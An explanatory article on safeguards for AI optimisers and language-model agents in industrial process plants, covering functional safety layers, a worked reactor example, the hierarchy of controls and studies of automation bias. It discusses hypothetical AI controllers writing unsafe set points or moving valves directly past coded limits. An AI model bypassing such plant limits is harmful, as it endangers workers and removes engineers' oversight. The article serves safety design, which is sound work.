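# Control-layer safeguards for AI in industrial process plants, and what they contribute to safety by design

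## How a process plant is controlled and protected, and where AI enters

A process plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or paper mill, makes its product by chemical or physical change inside vessels and pipes. For decades, computers have held temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near chosen values while operators watch from a control room. Separate equipment shuts the process down if it strays towards danger. Some companies now let artificial intelligence (AI) advise the operators or change the operating values directly. A control-layer safeguard, which many sources call a guardrail, is a check, limit or fallback in the plant's ordinary control system that restricts what an AI decision can do to the process.

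These safeguards have to fit into functional safety, an older discipline that covers the part of plant safety that depends on automatic systems acting correctly when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the two main functional safety standards. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants.

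### One control loop

The example here and in later sections is an invented reactor with illustrative numbers. It is a stirred tank in which a liquid undergoes an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the tank to carry the heat away.

| Temperature | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 150 °C | Normal set point, the target value that the controller holds |
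| 145 to 155 °C | Permitted band for the set point |
| 160 °C | Upper operating limit |
| 163 °C | High alarm in the control room |
| 170 °C | Automatic safety shutdown, or trip |

The temperature loop has a sensor in the tank, a controller, and a valve on the cooling water. The sensor sends the controller a measured temperature T. The controller subtracts the set point to get an error, e = T − T_set, and works out how far to open the valve:

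u = u₀ + K · (e + (1/τ) ∫ e dt)

Here u is the valve opening, u₀ its usual position, K the gain and τ a time constant. Suppose K is 5 percentage points of opening per degree. At 152 °C the error is 2 °C, so the first term opens the valve 10 points more than usual. The integral term keeps adjusting the valve while any error remains, which removes a lasting offset. Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control, and adding a term for the error's rate of change makes it PID.

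In many plants a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, does this arithmetic. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) describes how a PLC works in repeated scans, reading its inputs, executing its logic and then updating its outputs.

The equation doesn't include a check on whether the set point is sensible, so the loop will drive the tank towards 175 °C as readily as towards 150 °C. This matters greatly with an exothermic reaction, because reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between tank and coolant. For example, with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol and a jacket at 50 °C, raising the tank from 150 to 170 °C makes the reaction about 2.8 times faster, but the jacket removes only 1.2 times as much heat at the same water flow. Past some point, the reaction produces heat faster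 than the jacket can remove it until the reactant runs low, which chemical engineers call a thermal runaway.

### The layers around the loop

The loop belongs to the basic process control system (BPCS), the ordinary control system that keeps the process where operators want it. The current edition of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), defines the BPCS as a system that responds to signals from the process, its equipment, operators and "other programmable systems", and performs no safety instrumented function. An AI optimiser that sends set points to the BPCS fits this definition as one of those other programmable systems. Here, "control layer" means the BPCS and the supervisory functions that write to it. It excludes the safety system and the company's business networks.

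Alarms come next, and they prevent harm only if a person acts on them. HSE, Britain's safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action in one of every ten demands, which are events where a protection layer must act to prevent harm. HSE accepts that exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, but no lower.

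If the operator does not bring the process back under control, the safety instrumented system (SIS) takes over. It has its own sensors, logic and valves (called final elements). Each job it performs is called a safety instrumented function. In the example reactor, the function is to close the feed valve and open an emergency cooling line when the temperature reaches 170 °C. The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), requires the SIS to keep the process in the safe state until someone resets the system, unless the safety specification directs otherwise. By default, the standard also requires a means of manual shutdown, such as a push button, that does not depend on the SIS logic.

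Relief devices need no software. A relief valve, for example, opens mechanically when pressure exceeds its setting. The next layers out in IEC's scheme are measures that limit the consequences of a release, then the plant's emergency response, including evacuation procedures, and finally the response of the surrounding community. IEC also counts physical features such as vessel size as protection layers, and its 2016 edition opens with the advice that an inherently safe process design is usually the best protection.

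### Why the safety system stands apart

IEC 61511 lets a company build its BPCS to ordinary standards only if the BPCS is separate and independent enough not to compromise the SIS. The guidance part of the 2003 edition (IEC, 2003) explains this condition with the example of a single level sensor that serves both systems. The sensor fails and reads low, so the level controller opens its valve and the vessel fills. The high-level trip relies on the same sensor and never detects the rising level, so one fault both creates the danger and disables the protection. A shared thermometer in the example reactor would have the same effect if it stuck at 148 °C, because the controller would cut the cooling while the trip kept receiving 148 °C. Sharing a cooling valve causes the same problem, because if the valve jams shut, neither the controller nor the trip can open it.

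Separation therefore has to cover sensors, valves, logic and wiring. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) repeats four reasons for separation from the standard, in addition to avoiding shared failures. Separation leaves engineers free to change the BPCS, makes the SIS easier to validate, helps secure the SIS against unauthorised access, and reduces the analysis needed. The freedom to change the BPCS bears most directly on AI. A BPCS changes far more often than an SIS, and an AI model that its owner retrains every few months would add more changes. If the SIS is separate, the owner can make those changes without having to justify the trip again.

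The degree of separation between the BPCS and the SIS varies in practice. The 61508 Association, an industry body, describes designs ranging from air-gapped systems, with different networks and workstations and often different suppliers, to common systems, in which control and safety programs run in the same logic solver. In 2017 it found that common systems were still few, but that integrated systems, with separate logic on a shared network, were increasingly prevalent. It also noted that cyber risk rises with integration. If a misbehaving AI agent can reach an engineering workstation shared by the SIS and the BPCS, the plant is less protected from that agent than the diagram of layers suggests.

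### Grading the safety system

IEC 61511 grades each safety instrumented function by a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, each SIL corresponds to a range of probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails to act when needed.

| Level | Average PFD, low demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
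| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The risk reduction factor is the reciprocal of the PFD. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, an instrument maker, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands and SIL 2 at most one in 100. IEC says applications that need a single SIL 4 function are rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where they reasonably can. Functions that act more often, or continuously, have a separate scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

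The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. HSE warns that even if one component has a certified SIL, the plant must still confirm the SIL of the complete function.

The numbers also cover only part of what can go wrong. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure and predict. IEC distinguishes these random failures from systematic ones, which have a definite cause such as a specification mistake or a software bug. It holds that nobody can quantify systematic failures statistically in the same way. A wrong output from a trained model looks much more like a systematic failure than a random hardware failure, which is one reason nobody can simply look up a PFD for an AI controller.

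### Three technologies that people call AI

Plants used computers to optimise their set points long before anyone proposed a language model for the job. The established method is model predictive control (MPC). At each step the controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how temperatures, flows and compositions will respond to a series of future moves, and it picks the series that minimises a cost such as

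Σ (y − r)² + λ Σ (Δu)²

subject to y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

Here y is the predicted process value, r its target, u the control action and Δu the change in u between steps. The weight λ penalises abrupt moves. The controller carries out only the first move, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. Operating limits enter the calculation as explicit constraints that an engineer can read. These constraints apply to the model's predictions, so the real plant stays within the limits only as far as the model is accurate.

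A learned controller is usually trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a control policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward, often in a simulator. The resulting policy is a set of numerical parameters that nobody can check line by line. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) identifies hard limits on safety and quality, and the scarcity of experimental data, as key difficulties for reinforcement learning. It keeps the structured recipe that plant experts follow and uses reinforcement learning to tune only the parameters of the recipe and the controllers. On a simulated polymerisation reactor, this method came close to the best achievable performance with much less data.

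Language-model agents, the newest kind of AI in plant control, receive measurements, alarms and documents as text and return a command, often with a written reason. Part of their appeal is less work for engineers. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) lists what engineers must do in a conventional design, even for a simple process: find a model, encode objectives and constraints, tune the controller and validate it under disturbances. With a language model, they can state the intent in ordinary words. However, a limit written into the model's instructions is only text, and no solver enforces it.

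Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, compared the technologies on a simulated distillation column, a tower that separates two liquids by boiling. At the normal operating point, MPC beat PID in all five test scenarios, with a total deviation from target of 0.122 against PID's 0.836. Rosenthal then put a language-model agent above the same kind of MPC and let it choose new composition targets every five minutes. The agent cut the accumulated error to roughly a third of that of MPC alone when the column had to reach a new target away from its normal conditions, but its error was about ten times that of MPC alone when the task was to hold steady against a disturbance in the feed. Rosenthal advises leaving steady regulation to MPC and using a language model only where the plant needs re-planning. The main figures come from one simulated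 column and one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A second model family also did badly at disturbance rejection, so that finding looks more reliable than the agent's advantage in reaching new targets.

### Where AI can enter

AI's lightest role in a plant is to give advice. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), describes the usual pattern. Predictive models work close to the equipment, where they look for early signs of failure and support operators' decisions. Language models typically stay on the business network, where they may use data exported from the plant. AI is advisory if it only recommends actions, supervised if a person approves each action before it takes effect, and closed-loop if it writes to the control system itself.

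Most current research on language-model agents goes further than the agencies' pattern and gives the agent an operator's powers. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) point out that when a pump fails, the BPCS keeps regulating and the SIS acts only at its trip point, so the operator has to decide whether to start the standby pump or reduce the feed. Their agents would take on that role, sitting above the BPCS and unable to bypass the protective logic. They tested them on a simulated plant with eight PI loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety instrumented functions. Without any intervention, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With three of the four language models tested, and a validation step before each action, between five and eight did. These results come only from simulation, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) judges that language models are not yet ready to be deployed for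 fault handling in safety-critical plants. One gap it names is the lack of explicit checks against interlocks, operating limits and process physics before an action is carried out.

AI can also move the valves itself. The best-known case is a distillation column at a chemical plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan. PID and advanced process control had not coped with this column, and experienced staff had moved its valves by hand. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that a reinforcement-learning controller ran it for 35 consecutive days in early 2022 and then, after a maintenance shutdown, for most of a year. ENEOS Materials then adopted it permanently. Steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. Almost nothing else in this literature reports operation on a real column, but the source is a company announcement and does not describe the limits or the fallback around the controller. Language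 models have controlled equipment directly only at toy scale. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a cloud-hosted model sets the power of two small heaters on a laboratory kit.

The least visible entry point for AI is the control program. An engineer can use a language model to write PLC code, and the model's mistakes can remain in the program even though the model plays no part in running the plant. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* tests such code scan by scan on 301 tasks. In one example, a GPT-4o program copies a new value into the first of four bits, then copies each bit into the next in order, so all four end up with the new value. Every line is legal code, so a compiler does not flag the error. *PLCWorld* (2026) goes further by running generated programs against a simulated plant, because a controller's outputs change the state of the equipment, and that state limits what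 the controller can do next.

### One bad set point, layer by layer

Suppose a closed-loop optimiser supervises the example reactor. Its training data show yield increasing with temperature, so it extrapolates and writes a set point of 175 °C.

If the control layer checks set points against the permitted band of 145 to 155 °C, the BPCS rejects the value within one scan and keeps 150 °C, and the operator receives a message. Suppose instead that nobody configured the check.

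The controller now computes an error of −25 °C and, as designed, shuts the cooling valve completely. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, it passes the upper operating limit of 160 °C after ten minutes and sets off the high alarm after thirteen. The operator then has at most seven minutes before the trip, and probably fewer because the reaction is speeding up. The operator needs to take the loop away from the optimiser and open the cooling valve by hand, but on HSE's typical figure, one operator in ten will not do this correctly in time.

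At 170 °C the SIS acts on its own sensor. The feed valve closes, emergency cooling starts, and the company loses a day's production or more. If the function meets SIL 2, it fails in at most one of every hundred such events, but SIL 2 does not limit how often they occur. An optimiser that makes this mistake ten times as often puts ten times as many demands on the SIS, so accidents become ten times as frequent even though the safety system is unchanged. IEC's 2003 guidance gives the same warning about uncontrolled changes to the BPCS. If the trip fails, pressure builds until the relief valve lifts, and after that the plant depends on its emergency teams.

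How much of this protection applies depends on where the AI enters the control system. If an AI moves the cooling valve directly, it bypasses the check that set points fall between 145 and 155 °C, and the engineers would need limits on the valve or on the temperature itself. If an AI wrote the PLC program, the check itself may be wrong. Even a correct check always accepts a set point of 154 °C, including when scale has built up in the cooling jacket and it can no longer hold that temperature safely.

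## What safety by design means when AI makes operating decisions

The set-point check in the example reactor blocks a bad set point, but the tank still holds enough reactant for a runaway reaction. By safety by design, a chemical engineer may mean removing that reactant. A functional safety engineer usually means specifying the protection before the plant starts up, and a software developer usually means keeping intruders out. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has also come to cover milder harms, and different kinds of harm, than it does in safety science. A plant owner whose supplier calls an AI product safe by design should therefore ask what the supplier means.

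### Removing the hazard

Inherently safer design avoids a hazard instead of controlling it. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz set out the idea in the late 1970s, after a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough. His *Inherently Safer Plants* contrasts it with the usual procedure, in which engineers identify the hazards and then add protective equipment. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) gives four strategies: use less of the dangerous material, replace it, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that people make fewer mistakes.

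The toxic release at Bhopal in 1984 shows the value of the first strategy. The plant stored methyl isocyanate, an intermediate, but could have used the chemical as it was made. If it had, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*.

Kletz gives the example of a waterworks that adjusts the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Excess carbon dioxide doesn't dissolve, so the water cannot receive an overdose, even if an AI sets the dose at ten times the right level.

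However, a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Hendershot describes replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide, which removes the fire hazard but requires high temperature and pressure.

### Specifying protection before the plant runs

Functional safety belongs to the second meaning. A team works through the ways the process could go wrong, often in a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, and decides what protection each one needs. The protection is passive, active or procedural, terms defined in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Passive measures, such as a blast wall, need no human, mechanical or other energy input. Active measures, such as alarms and safety instrumented systems, detect a deviation and respond to it. Procedural measures depend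 on people following a policy or checklist. A coded limit on AI set points is an active measure.

This approach protects only against hazards the team thought of. Hendershot describes a plant whose staff had left a heated pipe full of waste material after each transfer for more than 20 years. One weekend it burst. Water in the waste and a failed steam-pressure controller had set off a decomposition reaction that nobody knew about. An optimiser that searches for better operating conditions may produce unusual combinations like this sooner than operators who keep to familiar settings.

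### Keeping intruders out

The third meaning comes from *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), by CISA and partner agencies in other countries. There, a product is "secure by design" if its manufacturer builds it to reasonably protect against malicious actors gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The guide also covers AI systems. A footnote defines "safety" as protecting customers from malicious cyber activity.

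Plants need this protection because the permitted band cannot stop an intruder who can rewrite it. But the optimiser that wrote 175 °C was an authorised user with valid credentials. It could have met every principle in the guide and still sent the same value.

### Why "guardrail" is a poor guide

McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, in the University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), argue that "guardrail" is a misleading word for AI safeguards because the metaphor is too simple and suggests a strength that nobody has measured. Highway engineers crash-test a roadside barrier and install it at a known bend, but few AI guardrails are tested or placed in a comparable way. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly argues that most of the filters and monitors layered around large general-purpose models work by rules of thumb and lack proof of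 what they cover. The criticism applies less to a numerical band in the BPCS, since an engineer can test that 155.1 °C fails and 154.9 °C passes. It still applies to the choice of 155 °C as the limit.

The York paper distinguishes extrinsic controls, which act on a system's observable behaviour, from intrinsic controls inside the model. The set-point band is extrinsic and works the same way whichever model sent the set point. Retraining the optimiser to avoid high temperatures is an intrinsic control.

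They also give a reason not to rely on a model to guard itself. If the optimiser checks its own set points before sending them, the same gap in its training data that led it to propose 175 °C can lead it to approve that value. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared thermometer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) makes the related point that safety training puts no barrier between a model's decision and the physical action. Even a well-trained model can meet conditions unlike its training data, and safety training alone provides nothing outside the model to stop an unsafe action.

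In place of the metaphor, the York authors rank controls in a hierarchy, as safety engineers do. The best-known hierarchy of controls, from occupational safety, has five ranks, with the strongest first:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by making the product through a reaction that gives off no heat.
2. Substitution puts something less hazardous in its place, such as a more dilute feed.
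3. Engineering controls use equipment to contain the hazard. Mechanical stops, coded limits and the trip at 170 °C all belong here.
4. Administrative controls rely on people, through procedures, training and approvals.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a heat-resistant suit, protects a worker whom the hazard has already reached.

Retraining a model is hard to classify. It resembles elimination because it acts on the source of the bad decisions, but nobody can inspect the new model and confirm that the error has gone.

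### The hierarchy on the example reactor

**Less reactant.** Suppose the tank holds 5,000 kg of liquid, of which up to 20%, or 1,000 kg, can be reactant that has not yet reacted. If cooling stops and all of it reacts, the temperature rises by

ΔT = w · q / c

Here w is the reactant's share of the mass, q is the heat released per kilogram of reactant (1,000 kJ), and c is the heat capacity of the liquid (2 kJ per kg per °C). The tank's temperature rises by 100 °C, from 150 °C to 250 °C. Suppose the tank can withstand only 200 °C.

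Now the company buys its feed already diluted to 8% reactant. The tank can hold at most 400 kg of reactant, which limits the temperature rise to 40 °C and the peak to 190 °C. If the tank starts from normal conditions, the feed is no hotter than the tank and there is no other source of heat, no sequence of set points or valve movements can push the temperature above that peak. This limit holds even if a prediction is wrong, the control program is corrupted or an intruder gets into the control system.

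Diluting the feed to 8% means the plant has to process 2.5 times as much liquid for the same output, and if the solvent is flammable, the extra solvent adds a fire hazard. The calculation covers only the known reaction, so an undiscovered decomposition at 185 °C would invalidate it. And if the AI controls the blending of the feed on site, it can also get the 8% wrong.

**A valve that cannot open too far.** At the original 20%, each kilogram of feed releases 200 kJ. The fully open feed valve passes 3 kg a second, enough to generate 600 kW, but the cooling jacket can remove at most 300 kW. A metal stop that limits the flow to 1.2 kg a second keeps the average heat release to 240 kW, even if the software signals the valve to open fully. The stop doesn't help if the AI shuts off the cooling water. It also doesn't help if the AI first runs the tank too cold, because reactant then accumulates and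 can react in a burst when the tank warms up. Kletz's distinction between passive and inherent safety also applies. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. The metal stop is passive too, and a crew could leave it out in the same way.

**A coded limit.** If the AI has no permission to edit the band, the band stops the 175 °C set point and still works when the model is replaced. It fails if the program that enforces it has a fault, and an AI that moves the valves directly bypasses it.

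**Operator approval.** An operator would probably refuse a request for 175 °C, but 154 °C looks ordinary, and the operator would need to know about the scale in the jacket to refuse it. Approval also helps little when an AI requests small changes every few seconds. HSE's figure of one failure in ten is for operators responding to alarms, so it doesn't measure how often they would catch a plausible but wrong recommendation.

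Retraining the optimiser on examples of runaway reactions may stop it from proposing 175 °C again. But retraining doesn't protect against a corrupted program or an intruder, and the new model may make mistakes that the old one didn't.

| Measure | Set point of 175 °C | AI opens the feed valve fully | Faulty or hacked control program | 154 °C with a scaled jacket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed diluted to 8% | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
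| Stop on the feed valve | Fails | Survives while cooling is on | Limits the feed only | Survives if the jacket can still remove 240 kW |
| Coded band on set points | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Operator approval | Probably survives | Only if the operator sees the request first | Fails | Probably fails |
| Retrained model | Perhaps | Perhaps | Fails | Perhaps, if it has data on the scale |

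"Survives" means that the vessel stays intact without help from the trip. The ranking holds at the top and bottom of the table but is less clear in the middle. The metal stop is simpler and harder to tamper with than the coded band, but it does not prevent the 175 °C set point, which the band rejects at once. Hendershot likewise says that the order of robustness (inherent, passive, active, procedural) usually holds, but not always.

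### What the control layer adds, and why it ranks lower

Risk combines how often an accident happens with how severe it is. A control-layer safeguard reduces the frequency. If it catches nine of every ten bad set points, one-tenth as many reach the trip, but the tank still contains 1,000 kg of reactant when one does. Diluting the feed makes an accident less severe whatever the cause, including a jammed cooling valve unrelated to AI. Dilution also doesn't depend on a sensor reading correctly or an engineer having entered the right number. For these reasons, the safeguard ranks below removing the hazard.

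The coded band is still worth having in a plant with the diluted feed, because it would also prevent a 190 °C peak that would probably ruin the product. The band also enforces an assumption that the hazard analysis may have relied on, that set points would stay between 145 and 155 °C because operators knew to keep them there. An optimiser could move them outside that range unless someone builds the limit into the control system.

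A control-layer safeguard is therefore part of safety by design in the second sense if its limits come from the hazard analysis and engineers install it before they connect the AI. A filter that a supplier adds after the AI's first bad decision does not qualify, because it is a repair.

The control layer can also completely remove one hazard, the AI's access to equipment it doesn't need. If the optimiser needs only the temperature set point, engineers can choose not to connect it to the feed valve. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering an agent's actions as it runs usually cannot make up for giving it too much access, and that some controls belong in the architecture. Removing unneeded access applies elimination to the AI, and costs far less than eliminating the reaction.

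### Plants that already exist

An owner who adds AI to a thirty-year-old reactor can rarely redesign the chemistry. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* acknowledges that avoiding hazards is often impossible for process or economic reasons. The EPA found estimates of $50 million to $900 million for modifying or replacing one type of refinery unit that uses highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. Risk to production is another obstacle. Kletz describes a rotating distillation machine that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment. Few companies bought it, because project managers would not risk a plant's output on new technology for a small saving on the whole project.

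American regulation has moved towards the owners' position. A 2024 rule required refineries and chemical plants to analyse safer alternatives, and required some of them to adopt at least one safety measure. In February 2026 the EPA proposed to drop both requirements for existing plants and keep the analysis for new processes. According to E&E News' *EPA targets Biden-era chemical accident prevention regs*, the change would exempt about 1,500 plants from the analysis. The EPA calculates that the duty to adopt measures would have to cut the cost of accidents by at least 60% to pay for itself, and says that layered protection may work as well as some inherently safer technologies. It also notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023.

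That is a reasonable case against compulsory rebuilding, though the accident costs in the calculation leave out some kinds of damage. We can learn little from it about AI, because the accident record comes from years when people and conventional controllers made nearly all the operating decisions.

Existing plants also have cheaper options than new chemistry. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2023) suggests heating a distillation column with a medium too cool to overpressure it, even if the condensers lose their cooling. It also suggests choosing pumps whose maximum pressure is below the relief valve's setting, and putting heating and cooling on the same electrical supply so that a power failure stops both. An AI cannot override any of these measures by changing a set point.

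AIChE recommends raising such questions during management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before changing equipment, software or procedures. Connecting an AI to the control system should trigger that review. The EPA's proposed analysis probably would not apply, because adding an optimiser to an old reactor does not make it a newly designed and built process. For the example reactor, reviewers could ask whether the cooling valve ever needs to close completely. If it doesn't, a metal stop that keeps it slightly open would slow the climb towards 170 °C and give the operator more than seven minutes between the alarm and the trip.

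## The case for keeping AI advisory

A plant can also prevent the 175 °C set point by giving the optimiser no way to write set points. In the advisory view, AI informs people, operators decide, and conventional controllers carry out the decision. The AI is not connected to the SIS. In the example reactor, 175 °C would only appear on a screen, and the tank would stay at 150 °C unless an operator entered the new number. Some versions also accept supervised AI.

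Much of what AI offers a control room is information, such as an early sign that a pump is failing, and a plant can use that without giving the AI write access. The hazard analysis hardly changes, because the plant keeps its existing controllers, limits and trips, and the team has already considered what a mistaken operator could do. If the AI breaks down, the operators switch it off and keep running the plant.

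There is also no accepted way to show that an AI is safe enough to act. The International Society of Automation (ISA) is a professional association that writes many of the industry's standards. Its November 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, describes machine learning as immature and poorly understood, with "no well-established assurance regime". The paper calls for standards and training, and does not conclude that AI should stay advisory. But a company that must decide before those standards exist has good reason to choose the role that needs the least assurance. ISA also insists that no AI failure may affect the reliability of the control system, and an AI that cannot write to that system nearly meets this condition by default.

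Foster (2026) argues in *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race* that AI should be "in the loop, not in charge", partly for reasons of accountability. Engineers can trace the cause when conventional logic fails, but a model's behaviour can drift, and the reasons for it may be impossible to reconstruct.

### What the security agencies advise

The view that AI should stay advisory has some official support in guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with seven partner agencies on 3 December 2025. The guidance covers operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies sort examples of AI use by the Purdue Model, a common scheme that numbers a company's networks from the equipment upwards.

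| Level | What is there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and valves | Supplying data to train models or identify deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operator screens | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
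| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant and business data |

In every use listed at levels 2 and 3, a person makes the final decision. The advisory view fits level 1 less well, because a model that balances loads inside a PLC already controls part of the plant.

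The agencies are blunter about language models, writing that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false data. This warning covers only safety decisions. A choice between 149 and 151 °C is an operating decision, and the agencies do not say where operating decisions end and safety decisions begin.

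They advise limiting AI's active control of a process without a human in the loop, citing both safety and delay. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control at thresholds set in advance.

They prefer a push-based data flow, in which the control network sends copies of its data outwards and the AI never holds a standing connection back in. An intruder who takes over the AI can still give the operators false advice, but has no standing connection through which to reach the cooling valve.

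The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for how often AI advice is wrong in a plant or how often operators notice.

### An advisory system on sale

Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, sells a product of this kind called Experion Operations Assistant. It combines a site's past data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. TotalEnergies tried it on a delayed coker at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. At the commercial launch in March 2026, after pilots with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies, Honeywell (2026) reported an average warning time of 5 to 10 minutes.

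These are the vendor's figures, but that much warning would be valuable. In the example reactor, the operator has seven minutes between the alarm and the trip. A warning 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would extend that to between 12 and 17 minutes.

Honeywell does not say how many warnings were false or how many events the assistant missed. Five forecasts is also a very small sample. Even if the assistant made exactly five and all were right, a system that is right 55% of the time would get five in a row right about once in twenty tries (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). When an operator acts on a warning and nothing happens, it's hard to tell whether the operator prevented an event or the warning was false.

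The assistant also shows how quickly an advisory product can become part of a system that makes decisions. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that includes the assistant but makes automated decisions as well as recommendations. It has a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. Other suppliers still focus on advice. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* describes AI agents that detect production problems and help staff resolve them. An owner who wants AI to remain advisory should probably leave out the connection that lets it write to the control system, since a software setting is easy to change at the next upgrade.

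### Whether advice improves decisions

Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested the idea behind such products in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*. They asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults on a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates propane from heavier hydrocarbons. Each student diagnosed some faults with ordinary alarms and others with a display that predicted alarms an average of 28 seconds ahead.

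Students took an average of 124 seconds to reach a diagnosis with the predictions and 144 without. They were no more accurate, scoring 0.65 out of 1 with predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The weakest third fell from 0.46 to 0.29, while the strongest third stayed at 0.94. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the scores, so the drop needs confirming. Still, the predictions seem to have saved time for people who understood the process without helping the others understand it. Honeywell's warnings come minutes ahead, which leaves more time to think.

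Recommending an action saves more time. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant and recruited 48 people, mostly students. About half had an AI system that diagnosed the fault and proposed steps. In the first scenario, a failed pressure controller, the AI system cut the average time to the first correct move from 276 seconds to 107. In the second, a failed nitrogen supply, it cut the time from 267 seconds to 63. The gain in the third scenario was not statistically significant.

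However, when the researchers interrupted participants to ask about the state of the plant and what would happen next, those with AI support gave worse answers. They acted faster but understood the process less well. This does little harm while the advice is good, but the experiment was not designed to test bad advice.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured it in 56 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system, a task designed to resemble control-room work. The students trained for half a day, then diagnosed and repaired faults such as blocked valves and broken sensors.

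One group of 14 worked without help. A second received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and a third received a diagnosis and a list of actions. The fourth group's aid carried out the repair itself once the student approved. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. The aid was then right 18 times in a row before giving a wrong diagnosis on the next fault.

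Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. So the fault was not especially hard to diagnose, and the aid misled students who could probably have identified it themselves. In earlier experiments with similar simulations, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

The students who carried out the repair by hand did no better than those who only approved it. Of those who did it by hand, 43% were misled when given only a diagnosis and 50% when given a list of actions, compared with 36% of those who only approved it. With 14 people in each group, these differences mean little. Making an operator type in the set point instead of clicking "accept" may therefore do little to catch a bad one.

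Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that some looked at the contradiction without taking it in. A box that operators tick to confirm they have checked the data would not have prevented these eleven students' mistake.

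The aid was still worth having on average. Aided students diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, while unaided students got about 9% wrong. If people follow an aid in 43% of the cases where it is wrong, their error rate is 0.43 times the aid's. That stays below 9% as long as the aid is wrong less than about one time in five.

That is an argument for having advice, but operator approval looks weak as protection against the AI's own mistakes, because 43 of every 100 wrong recommendations would get through. That is over four times the failure rate HSE typically assumes for operators responding to alarms, which prompt them to look for a problem rather than offer an answer as a recommendation does.

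### Students and professionals

Findings about automation bias in laboratory students may not apply to operators, who have more experience and more at stake. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that, across the studies it collected, the bias was much weaker or absent when experts performed a task from their own work. Many of the studies that showed a clear effect used paid online workers with no stake in the result.

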